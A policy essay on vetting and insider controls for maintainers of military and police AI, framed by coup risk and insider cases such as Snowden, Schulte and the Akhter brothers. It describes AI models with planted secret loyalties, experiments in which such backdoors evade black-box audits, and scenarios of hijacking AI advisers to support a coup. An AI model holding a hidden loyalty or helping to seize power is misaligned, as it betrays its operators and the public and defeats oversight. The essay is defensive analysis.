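# Vetting and Insider Controls for the Engineers Who Maintain Military and Police AI

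## Coup-proofing and the engineers behind automated forces

Vetting is how an organisation decides whom to trust with access to its systems. Insider controls are the rules and checks it applies to people who already have authorised access. Armed forces have used both for decades, mostly to protect secrets. Now that weapons, sensors and command posts increasingly run on AI and other software, vetting and insider controls are also needed to prevent the people who build and update that software from using it to seize power or handing it to someone who will.

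### What a coup needs

A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by people inside the state, usually with part of its armed forces. In a self-coup, a leader who already holds office seizes unlawful power. By one count, plotters attempted 457 coups between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded.

Coup plotters rarely need much of the army. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists several examples: 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, 60 troops removed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such small groups need other armed forces to stay out of the way. Those forces may do so because they fear bloodshed, believe the plotters have wide support, or cannot tell what is happening until it is over. In Gabon, outside forces did intervene. The soldiers arrested M'Ba in February 1964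 (Davidson and colleagues date the coup to 1963), and French troops restored him to office within about two days.

Coup-proofing is what governments do so that their own forces cannot or will not overthrow them. The oldest method is to choose officers for loyalty, often from the ruler's own family or sect. Rulers also rotate commanders before they can build a following, have security agencies watch them, and raise a second army to counter the regular one. Quinlivan, in *Coup-proofing* (1999), found many of these methods in Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, along with generous funding for the parallel forces and encouragement of technical skill in the regular army. None of these methods is dependable. President João Goulart of Brazil filled the high commands with officers he thought reliable, and some of them joined the coup that removed him in 1964. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the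 Middle East and North Africa between 1950 and 2013, concludes that sophisticated coup-proofing keeps rulers in office longer, but the general risk of a coup stays high. Weakening an army to prevent a coup may also leave it unable to defeat other enemies.

### From officers to maintainers

All of these methods work on people, because until recently armed force depended on people. A general who gives an illegal order needs soldiers to carry it out, and they can refuse, stall, or go home. A drone or targeting system has no such safeguard unless someone builds one into its software, and the next update can remove it.

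An automated security force is a military or police force whose weapons, sensors or decisions depend on AI and other software. In such a force, some of the power that officers once held passes to the maintainers, the engineers, administrators and technicians, employed or contracted, who build, update and operate the systems.

In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande write that one small piloted drone in Ukraine needs a crew of three to six people to hit a target. The crew includes a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who makes the decision. Any of them can refuse. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone, but a single battle management system, Delta, ties them together. Bondar and Mande see software as the only way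 to shrink these crews. If they are right about where this leads, the crews will shrink but the shared software will remain, and it may take only a few people to change it.

Maintainers do not fully control the AI models they maintain. A modern model's behaviour comes from training, which sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, rather than from code that someone writes line by line. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that a security tool can flag a change to ordinary code, whereas poisoned training data leaves no obvious trace in the finished system. This makes both honest mistakes and deliberate tampering hard to find.

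### The argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*

In an April 2025 paper for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued that a very small group, perhaps one person, could use advanced AI to take over a state, even an established democracy. Their paper is the fullest statement of this danger, and it names three risk factors.

An AI system has singular loyalty if it openly obeys one leader. Even a dictator today needs enough soldiers and civil servants to cooperate, and machines that obey one person would end that dependence. Such machines could be introduced without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival power buys robots to replace its soldiers and has them trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first when the two conflict.

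An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution that runs it but covertly works for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think this would most likely begin inside a leading AI company, well before any army is involved. Since AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a compromised generation could pass its loyalty to the next, until it reaches military systems that have no visible fault.

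Exclusive access would matter even if armies deployed no autonomous weapons. If a few executives or officials had sole use of AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design and strategy, they could secretly build up a force or get help planning a conventional coup. If armies had already deployed autonomous weapons, the same people could hack into them. The three factors also reinforce each other. For example, a company head whose AI workforce obeys nobody else can tell it to plant the secret loyalties.

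All this assumes AI that did not exist when the report came out. Its scenarios need systems that surpass top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Davidson and colleagues say plainly that every one of their risk factors depends on capabilities much more advanced than those of April 2025. On the robotic half, at least, armies are not there yet. CSIS holds that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy in the drone itself, and that Russia has come closest with a model called the V2U. (The same paper later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems, so the boundary is evidently not a sharp one.)

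Davidson and colleagues worry most about heads of state, military officials and AI company executives, which is awkward when those same people run the vetting. Engineers are a lesser concern, but a senior employee or an insider working for a foreign power could also plant a secret loyalty in an AI system. Engineers are also a safeguard. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent system unnoticed, partly because doing so took so much technical work. As AI does more of that work, fewer people are in a position to notice.

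### What researchers have shown about secret loyalty

*AI-Enabled Coups* treated secret loyalty largely as a forecast. Researchers have since defined it more exactly and built small examples. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says a model has a secret loyalty when somebody has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and has not disclosed this to its operators, auditors or users. The loyalty can be narrow or broad, both in how often it becomes active and in how much freedom the model has to choose what to do. The narrowest kind is an ordinary backdoor, in which a fixed trigger produces a fixed action. A model with the broadest kind would treat every interaction as a possible opportunity to help its hidden principal. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that hidden loyalties should be treated separately because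 public scrutiny and market pressure can perhaps deal with a loyalty that is written down, but not with one designed to escape them.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first test models with narrow secret loyalties, in three sizes. Each model favoured a particular politician under specific conditions and otherwise behaved like a normal assistant. When the conditions held, the models acted on the loyalty in about 70% of test conversations. Lamerton and Roger then tried five techniques for detecting the loyalty by questioning the finished models. None worked unless the auditor already knew which politician the model favoured, and with that knowledge the best technique succeeded 17% of the time. Inspecting the training data worked much better. It identified planted examples even when they made up a small share of the data, though less precisely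 as that share fell.

These models were modest and their loyalty was crude, and a chatbot that encourages an extremist is very different from a robot battalion. For maintainers, the important finding is that the successful check was on the training data. An army that buys a finished model and questions it may learn very little. To inspect the training data, it needs access to the development process and some reason to trust the developers. Even that may not be enough. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that traits can pass into a model through data that looks innocent.

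### How far the US military depends on AI

In May 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements to put commercial AI on its Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7 classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Level 6 handles information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The article adds that it was not clear how the department would use the new tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was absent because of a dispute over safety restrictions on military use, according to *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026).

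Use of generative AI in the department has grown fast. Roughly 80,000 people there used it at the start of the second Trump administration. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial AI models, and by the following June its Chief Digital and AI Office reported more than 1.6 million users (CDAO, 2026). In September a senior official said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, and that about half a million of them used generative AI nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026). These counts are not entirely reliable. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) appeared within about a day of Harper's article, yet the number of users in one week cannot exceed the number who have ever logged on.

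Much of what people do on GenAI.mil is back-office work, so these numbers reflect office habits more than armed force. The Maven Smart System, software for intelligence and targeting, is a better indicator. Harper reports that more than 100,000 personnel use it. In March 2026, the Pentagon made it a formal program of record.

Maven and GenAI.mil are both decision-support systems, in which software sorts information and suggests options and a person decides. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to apply that definition to the software directing the drones as well as to the drones, because more and more of the real decision happens in that software. The distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons is still worth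 keeping when considering coups, because a person who makes the decision can refuse.

That refusal depends on accurate information. In another of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, officers break into an AI advice system on which most of the military relies, and use it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. This keeps everyone else from acting, which a coup also needs, without using armed robots. The scenario assumes heavy reliance on one adviser, whereas GenAI.mil offers several companies' models. However, it offers them all through one portal, so the people who administer it could pose a similar risk.

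### Leak, disable, alter, command

A maintainer who turns against the force can do four things. They can leak secrets, source code or model weights. They can disable a system so that it fails when its users need it. They can alter a system so that it keeps running but behaves differently, for example by ignoring certain targets or carrying a secret loyalty. Or they can take command of the system, using it as designed but giving it orders they have no right to give, or passing that ability to someone else.

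Information security has long used a similar list. Its three standard goals are confidentiality, integrity and availability, and leaking, altering and disabling are roughly the ways to defeat them. Banerjee and Aarne argue that for AI systems, confidentiality gets growing attention and market forces protect availability, because outages cost companies money, while integrity gets too little attention. They probably underestimate the risk to availability in a military setting. Lost revenue gives a company good reason to prevent ordinary outages, but that incentive protects much less against an engineer who wants certain units grounded on a particular night. Taking command fits the list poorly, since a system can be secret, intact and fully working and still obey the wrong person.

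Most vetting was developed to prevent leaks. A security clearance is a government's decision, after investigation, to let a person access classified information. Investigators ask about allegiance, but they do so to decide whether to grant that access. A coup needs one of the other three acts. Plotters could disable systems to keep loyal units from intervening, or alter or command systems to acquire armed units of their own. A leak helps plotters mainly as a first step, when it exposes a password or key.

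A memorandum on AI in national security that President Trump signed in June 2026 addresses part of this problem. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, it orders agencies to ensure that nobody, including vendors, can "disable, degrade, or modify" AI that American forces rely on without prior approval. The order restricts tampering, but it does less about an insider who takes command of an unmodified system and nothing about a leader who approves a modification for a self-coup.

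Clearances, monitoring and divided authority over software changes resemble the old coup-proofing methods of choosing loyal officers, watching them and setting one force against another. It is unclear whether these controls can keep maintainers from taking part in a coup, as coup-proofing was meant to do with officers, and how much they would reduce a force's effectiveness, since coup-proofing often left armies worse at fighting.

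## Finding who has the most access: administrators and contractor technicians

Before a force can vet or watch its maintainers, it needs a list of everyone who can change its software and what each of them could do without help. Armies keep exact rolls of their officers, but software access is harder to list because it comes from accounts, passwords and keys, and people often keep old ones when they change jobs. Privileged access means rights to change a system, its users or its records, beyond the rights of an ordinary user. Motherboard reported from a later audit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had no reliable list of people with privileged access when the contractor Edward Snowden left with its secret files in 2013.

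The Pentagon has begun to build part of such a list. Katie Arrington, then its acting chief information officer, told a House committee in 2025 that every system in the department had to connect by the last quarter of fiscal 2026 to an identity provider, a central service that checks who is logging on. Good records from that service would show who can log on to each system, but not which of those people could ground a fleet of drones. They would also miss engineers who write the software on a vendor's own network.

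### What each role can do alone

A useful inventory lists what a person in each role could do alone, whether anyone would notice, and how fast the force could undo it. The entries below are rough estimates for a force with ordinary security that does not require a second person to approve changes. Its machines run only signed builds, meaning software with a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a secret key approved it.

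| Role | What one person could do alone | Would anyone notice? | How fast could the force undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data staff | Add examples that change a model's behaviour in rare situations | Probably not by testing the finished model; perhaps by inspecting the data | Weeks or months, to find the data, retrain and retest |
| Model trainers | Change what training rewards, or substitute one set of model weights for another | Only if colleagues keep records of training runs and compare them | Hours if a clean earlier model exists; otherwise weeks or months |
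| Build and release engineers | Send an unapproved change to the whole force | Fairly likely, if someone compares the released software with the approved version | Hours for connected machines; days or more for units out of contact |
| Signing-key holders | Make any software look official to every machine that trusts the key | The machines would accept it; people would notice only from a record the key holder cannot edit | Days to months, because every machine needs a new key |
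| System and cloud administrators | Read, lock or delete data, create accounts, switch off logging | Deletion, at once; quiet changes to accounts or logs, perhaps never | Minutes to close an account; hours or days to restore data from separate backups |
| Field technicians | Disable or alter the machines they service | Usually at the next inspection or use | Hours for each machine |

The estimate for training-data staff follows from Lamerton and Roger's experiments with planted loyalties. The estimate for release engineers depends on someone reviewing the software before release, which is becoming less common. According to Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026), one Army platform delivers code for cyber defence every day with little human review. Detection then depends mostly on automated checks, so the people who maintain those checks belong in the inventory too.

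Speed matters more in a coup than in most other security threats. Plotters may need to keep loyal units out of the way for only one night, so damage that takes three days to repair could be as useful to them as permanent damage. An administrator or a key holder could act on the night of the coup. Someone who tampers with training data would have to start months earlier and hope that the change survives retraining, but would leave less evidence. Field technicians can usually reach only the machines in front of them, so plotters would need many of them.

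In a small team, the same engineer may write, approve and release a change, and an inventory that lists only job titles will not show this. Programs also have accounts, and whoever controls a program can use that account's rights.

### A force with 2,000 maintainers

A hypothetical force has 2,000 cleared maintainers, of whom 200 can change code that reaches the force and 20 hold signing or release rights. If one maintainer in 1,000 turns against the force each year, it should expect two such people a year among the 2,000, one every five years among the 200, and one every fifty years among the 20.

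This is a good argument for keeping the last group small. But the arithmetic assumes that people turn at random, and plotters who knew the organisation would target the 20 and might need to recruit only one. The count of 200 could also mislead, because it covers only code. Someone who prepares training data or runs the cloud servers may be among the other 1,800 and still be able to change what the force does.

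### The Army's NGC2 memo

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders through shared software. In September 2025, the defence company Anduril was building a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms. Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, wrote in an internal memo about the prototype on 5 September, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," and added that the Army could not verify the software either.

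According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, any authorised user of the system could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or need, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment. Chiulli concluded that an adversary could probably get in and stay there undetected. Mark Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* also quotes a complaint about a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight. Chiulli listed insider threats, outside attacks and spilled data among the resulting dangers.

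Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns. A Palantir spokesperson said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in Palantir's own platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said that the review had helped the Army and the vendor sort and reduce the flaws. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) reports that they did so immediately. All this may well be true, since Chiulli was describing an early prototype, and reviewers examine prototypes to find such problems. But neither Anduril's reply nor Garciga's shows whether NGC2 now logs what its users do, which was the most serious gap in protection against insiders.

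The Army has since expanded the system quickly. In June 2026 it put Anduril in charge of the common data layer, the shared source of information for all of NGC2's applications, with Palantir and the software company Raft as partners, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). Anduril won that role over Lockheed Martin, which had spent nearly a year developing a parallel system. In July the Army tested NGC2 in a 10,000-person exercise in the California desert and declared it ready to scale. *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* (Ceder, 2026) reports that on 30 September the Army gave Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years.

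The first $162.8 million will extend the data layer to I Corps, which covers the Pacific. III Armored Corps in Texas had already begun receiving the basic layers, according to Lawrence's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026). The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. GAO, Congress's auditor, objected in *Army Modernization* (2026) that the Army had neither a detailed schedule nor an estimate of the full cost.

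Security has improved in at least one respect. Army officials told reporters in August that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). In a recent test, monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and quarantined it automatically. These checks target software, so they are more likely to catch a bad application than an authorised person misusing a good one. Axios also reports that NGC2 has more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, so a full inventory of its maintainers would have to cover those vendors' staff as well as the Army's own.

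### Snowden and the NSA's response

Snowden worked for the NSA through contractors, including as a systems administrator in Hawaii. Administrators need wide access to keep systems running, and Snowden used it to copy a huge number of documents unrelated to the job. Nobody else had to approve the copying, and nobody stopped it. The House intelligence committee reported that the mass downloading began in mid-2012, about two weeks after managers reprimanded Snowden over a workplace dispute. Snowden's defenders contest much of the committee's account.

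In August 2013 the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said that the agency would cut its systems administrators by about 90%. It also drew up 40 measures against insiders under the name "Secure-the-Net". The Defense Department's inspector general examined seven of them in the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The NSA had carried out four, at least in part:

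- It had developed a new model for system administration.
- It had counted its administrators.
- It had added a second step to their logins.
- It had required two people to be present for access to data centres and machine rooms.

The other three were closer to what Snowden had done. Government Executive (2017) reported that the NSA had not fully introduced technology to oversee privileged users, and had not effectively reduced the number of those users or the number of people it authorised to move data on removable media.

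Yet the agency did cut its administrators, according to FCW's *Watchdog* (2017). The two findings are compatible because administrators are only some of the people with privileged access. Poor records were a deeper problem. *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden*, by Bruce Schneier, quotes the journalist Marcy Wheeler, who noticed that the NSA had no solid documentation of how many privileged users or data-transfer staff it had. Without a starting number, the agency could not show that it had reduced either group.

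In 2016 the Pentagon's auditors counted multi-person access to data centres and equipment rooms among the measures the NSA had completed. In 2018 the NSA's own inspector general found that the agency had still not carried out its plans for this control, according to a Daily Beast article reposted on the Interesting People mailing list. The control may have lapsed, or the auditors may have given credit for a rule that covered only some rooms.

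### Schulte and Teixeira

Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA and helped administer the servers that held them. In April 2016, after a feud with a colleague and a transfer to another branch, he restored his own rights to a project that was no longer his. Managers noticed, gave him a warning and took administrator rights away from the developers. Within days, Schulte used access he had kept to copy the archive of tools and delete logs.

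The CIA found out about the theft in March 2017, when WikiLeaks began to publish the material. An internal task force concluded that users had shared administrator passwords and that nobody had monitored activity on the system. It added that the agency might still not have known about the theft if the thief had given the files to a foreign state instead. A judge sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison in 2024 for the leak and other crimes. The CIA had not clearly separated the people who wrote the tools from the people who ran the servers, and it had no logs that Schulte couldn't access.

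Jack Teixeira was a junior airman who maintained computer networks for an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He held a top-secret clearance because those networks carried top-secret intelligence, but his job did not require him to read most of it. From 2022 until his arrest in April 2023, he shared classified material with friends on the chat platform Discord, apparently to impress them.

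Teixeira's supervisors caught him taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022 and told him to stop. In October they told him to stop looking into intelligence beyond his job, and in January 2023 a colleague again saw him viewing material unrelated to his job. He kept his access throughout. The Air Force inspector general reported in December 2023 that some people in the unit had deliberately withheld details from security officials because they feared the officials would overreact. The report also criticised weak supervision on night shifts. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, and a judge later sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison. The unit needed limits on what its technicians could read and a way to report concerns that did not depend on their supervisors' judgement.

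### Laatsch and Williams

Nathan Laatsch was an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division, which looks for employees who might betray secrets. He joined in 2019 and held a top-secret clearance. In early 2025 he emailed a friendly foreign government and offered it classified information because he objected to the Trump administration. ClearanceJobs, citing the Washington Post, identifies the country as Germany. The country's officials reported the offer to the United States, and an FBI agent then posed as their representative. On 1 May 2025 Laatsch left a thumb drive with nine classified documents in a park in Virginia. The FBI arrested him later that month. He pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026 and faces sentencing on 27 January 2027, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*.

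No public account describes a warning sign that Laatsch's office saw before he sent the email. Laatsch thought his job protected him. He told the supposed foreign contact that his colleagues could not easily open a case on him in secret, because they would first have to change his permissions and he would notice. He may have been boasting, and investigators did watch him for weeks without his noticing. But if he was right about the permissions, the office had no way to investigate its technical staff on a system that those staff did not run. ClearanceJobs also points out how much depended on luck. A less friendly government might have said nothing about the email. ClearanceJobs compares Laatsch with Jonathan Toebbe, who offered US Navy nuclear secrets to Brazil in 2020 and whom the intended recipient also exposed.

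Peter Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and its close allies. Over three years he stole eight components of these tools and sold them to a Russian broker whose clients include the Russian government. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Williams admitted that the thefts cost the company $35 million.

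Williams spent the proceeds on watches, jewellery, luxury holidays and property, which might have served as a warning. Trenchant had a clearer warning when it learned that one of its products had leaked. TechCrunch reported in 2025 that Williams had the widest access to the company's secure network and that Trenchant put him in charge of investigating the leak. Trenchant had no limit on what its senior managers could copy and no investigator who did not answer to them.

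### The Akhter brothers

Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for Opexus, a Washington company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to break into government computers and had gone to prison. Opexus still hired Muneeb in October 2023 and Sohaib in March 2024. Its background checks went back only seven years, according to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*, although anyone who searched for the brothers' names online could have read about the case. Opexus has since extended its standard check to ten years, which would have covered the 2015 guilty pleas when the brothers applied but would no longer cover them today.

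Another warning came on 1 February 2025. At Muneeb's request, Sohaib looked up the password of a person who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and one of them used it to get into that person's email, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. The company stored the password in readable form, and no control stopped an employee from retrieving it.

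After learning of Sohaib's conviction, Opexus fired both brothers in an online meeting on 18 February. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), the company cut off Sohaib's access at about 4:50 p.m. but left Muneeb's working. By 4:56 Muneeb had begun deleting a government database, and two minutes later he deleted a Department of Homeland Security database. Within about an hour he had deleted roughly 96 databases. The brothers asked an AI tool for commands they did not know.

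Muneeb pleaded guilty to computer fraud and wire fraud in April 2026, and a jury convicted Sohaib in May of conspiracy, password trafficking and illegal possession of firearms. The Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026. Opexus says it helped its customers restore data. The obvious missing control was a rule to close both accounts before the meeting. Even if someone forgot to close them, one employee should not have been able to delete dozens of live government databases without anyone else's agreement.

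### What the cases have in common

All these people started with access that an employer had given them. In most of the cases, someone had reason to worry beforehand, but no one removed all of the person's access in time. Managers reprimanded Snowden, warned Schulte and admonished Teixeira, and the Akhters had criminal records. Better clearance decisions might have kept out the Akhters, but would have done less to stop Schulte or Laatsch, whose grievances seem to have developed after they were hired.

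The cases also lacked similar controls. Nobody had to approve an unusually large copy or deletion. Often, the people with the most access could reach the logs or had a part in the investigations that might have exposed them. Employers were slow to learn what had happened, and in at least four cases they found out through journalists, WikiLeaks, Discord or a foreign government.

These cases provide little evidence about coups. Nearly all of them are leaks, though the Akhters also committed sabotage. None of these insiders altered a weapon's behaviour or took command of armed units, and none was trying to seize power. Most worked alone, whereas coup plotters might have help from colleagues, or from superiors who could approve their access and tell investigators to stop.

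The cases show how much one person can do with a single account. Muneeb Akhter deleted about 96 databases in about an hour, and an hour might be enough on the night of a coup. The cases show less about quiet tampering than about theft, because leaks tend to be discovered when someone publishes or sells the material, while an insider who secretly changed a model's training data might never appear in a court record.

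## Deciding whom to trust: security clearances

Once a force has listed the people who can change its software, it must decide which of them to trust. The United States relies mainly on security clearances for this. Snowden, Schulte, Teixeira and Laatsch all held top-secret clearances, so a clearance doesn't guarantee loyalty. Clearances reduce some risks, but they may not reduce the risk of a coup.

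### The US procedure

An applicant for a clearance must first be sponsored by a government agency or an approved contractor for a job that requires one. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes the steps that follow. The applicant fills in a detailed questionnaire and may have to give fingerprints. The agency runs quick checks of identity, citizenship, credit and police records. An investigator then verifies the answers, collects more records and interviews references and often the applicant. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts more than 95% of these investigations. An adjudicator, a trained official at the sponsoring agency, then reads the file and decides whether to grant the clearance. Some agencies also require a polygraph test or a psychological examination.

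The three levels of clearance are confidential, secret and top secret. Even a cleared person is supposed to see only the information their job requires, a rule Teixeira's unit failed to enforce.

The depth of the investigation depends on the job. Investigators have long used five tiers, which the Trusted Workforce 2.0 reform cuts to three, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025). The low tier covers low-risk jobs and basic access to buildings and computers, the moderate tier covers confidential and secret clearances, and the high tier covers top-secret ones. In April 2026 the FBI became the first agency approved to investigate under the new standards, and the others have until the end of fiscal 2027, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Most maintainers who hold a clearance today therefore got it under the old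 system.

A full investigation can take months, so an agency may grant interim access after quick checks. Jones's *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, a job-board article, cites 2017 Pentagon figures on 486 contractors who were refused a clearance. Of these, 165 had already received interim eligibility. In 151 of those cases, the applicant had not disclosed a problem that the quick checks then missed. Interim access is a poor idea for anyone who can sign or release software, since a few weeks may be enough to do the damage.

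Someone denied a clearance can usually appeal. Under a 1995 executive order, people facing denial may appear in person before an authority other than the one that investigated them. In February 2026 the Pentagon's general counsel decided that DCSA had broken this rule by holding its own hearings for service members and civilian staff. The Department of War's *Legal Determination* (2026) declares the resulting decisions void and sends the cases to a separate body, the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals. It also criticises DCSA for not allowing lawyers and witnesses. An agency that both investigates engineers and hears their appeals may treat them unfairly, and it also has a great deal of power over who maintains the force's software. Agency heads can still suspend anyone's access at any time, so an appeal does not keep a suspected engineer at work.

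### The 13 guidelines

Adjudicators judge every case by Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017). The directive, issued by the Director of National Intelligence as Security Executive Agent, lists 13 areas of concern. Adjudicators consider the "whole person", including how serious and how recent a problem was, and whether the applicant has dealt with it. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues explain in *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief* that no single problem automatically disqualifies an applicant, but that adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

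The last column of this table is an estimate of how each group of guidelines would work against a supporter of a domestic power grab.

| Concern | Guidelines | Example of a problem | Would it expose the supporter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional order | A (allegiance) | Supporting a group that uses force or illegal means to overthrow the government | Yes, if investigators learn of the support and regard the group's aims as unlawful |
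| Foreign ties | B (foreign influence), C (foreign preference), L (outside activities) | Hiding contacts with a foreign government | Only if a foreign country is involved |
| Money | F (finances) | Unpaid debts or unexplained wealth | Only if someone is paying them |
| Conduct and health | D (sexual behaviour), E (personal conduct), G (alcohol), H (drugs), I (psychological conditions), J (crime) | Lying on the questionnaire | Only if they lie or have an unrelated problem |
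| Security habits | K (protected information), M (information technology) | Changing a computer system without permission | Only if they have already broken the rules |

Guideline A is the only one that deals directly with loyalty to the constitutional order. It covers sabotage, treason and sedition, as well as sympathy with people who use force or "any other illegal or unconstitutional means" to overthrow the government, stop officials from doing their jobs or deprive others of their rights. The wording fits a coup plotter well, but the Security Executive Agent concedes that "there is no positive test for allegiance", so adjudicators can only look for signs of disloyalty.

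Clearance reviewers seldom seem to find disloyalty. Money was a reason for 378 of the 486 refusals in 2017, and allegiance was not among the listed reasons. In the same figures, allegiance appeared once among 114 suspensions. Henderson (2019) points out that most problems people would think of as disloyalty come under the two guidelines on foreign influence and foreign preference. In practice, reviewers look for disloyalty mainly as attachment to another country.

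Britain requires developed vetting for regular access to top-secret material. The process includes a long interview about the applicant's private life. The government's *DV guidance pack for applicants* describes the interview as voluntary, but people who decline it cannot get the clearance. The concerns listed in British policy include attempts to undermine parliamentary democracy by political, industrial or violent means. This is broader than Guideline A, but a British vetting officer would have just as much trouble identifying a sympathiser who has not yet acted.

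### How a supporter of a power grab could pass

A security clearance investigation could miss an engineer who thinks the president should stay in office whatever the courts or voters decide. Such an engineer may have no debts, foreign relatives or criminal record and belong to no violent group, and friends and colleagues may describe them as a patriot. Asked about plans to overthrow the government, the engineer can honestly say no, because in their view the president is the government and the courts are the ones breaking the constitution. A polygraph would not help either, since the engineer is not lying.

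An engineer may have no hostile plans when the investigator visits, and plotters might not make contact for another five years. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) reports that most known insiders became a threat only after joining the organisation, and that fewer joined with hostile intentions. An initial check therefore has little to find in most cases, even if the investigator does everything right.

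A self-coup makes the problem worse, because the unlawful order would come from someone the engineer is used to obeying. SEAD 4 does not apply to the president or vice president, so the person giving the order need not have passed any vetting. Investigators could ask applicants about their politics, but a leader could use the same questions to remove opponents.

Guideline A could still keep out people who have openly supported political violence. It would be much less effective against those who have kept such views to themselves, or whose loyalties become a problem only when a leader breaks the law.

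### The base-rate problem

Suppose the hypothetical force described earlier did have a test for disloyalty. Two of its 2,000 maintainers are disloyal. The test catches 80% of disloyal people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. On average, it flags 1.6 of the two disloyal maintainers (2 × 0.8) and about 100 of the 1,998 loyal ones (1,998 × 0.05). Only about 1.6% of the people it flags are therefore disloyal (1.6 ÷ 101.5).

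This is the base-rate problem. Disloyal people are so rare that even a test that wrongly flags only a small share of loyal people produces far more false alarms than real discoveries. If the force dismissed everyone the test flagged, it would lose about a twentieth of its engineers, and there would still be a 36% chance that at least one of the two disloyal people had passed, assuming the test's errors are independent.

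The test would still be useful. A maintainer who passes it has about a 0.02% chance of being disloyal, down from 0.1% before the test. A second test of the same quality, given only to the people the first one flagged, would leave about five loyal people and 1.3 disloyal ones, few enough to investigate properly. These figures assume that the two tests make mistakes independently, but two interviewers who read the same file may well make the same mistakes.

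Testing a small group also produces fewer false alarms to investigate. Among the 20 people in the example who hold signing or release rights, the test would wrongly flag about one, and a force can investigate one person thoroughly.

### Evidence on polygraphs

A polygraph examiner records heart rate and other physical responses while asking questions, then judges from the recordings whether the person was lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives an example in which 10,000 employees, including ten spies, take a test assumed to be more accurate than the evidence supports. If the examiners set the test to catch 80% of the spies, eight spies and 1,598 loyal employees fail. If they set it to limit false alarms, only 39 loyal employees fail, but eight of the ten spies pass.

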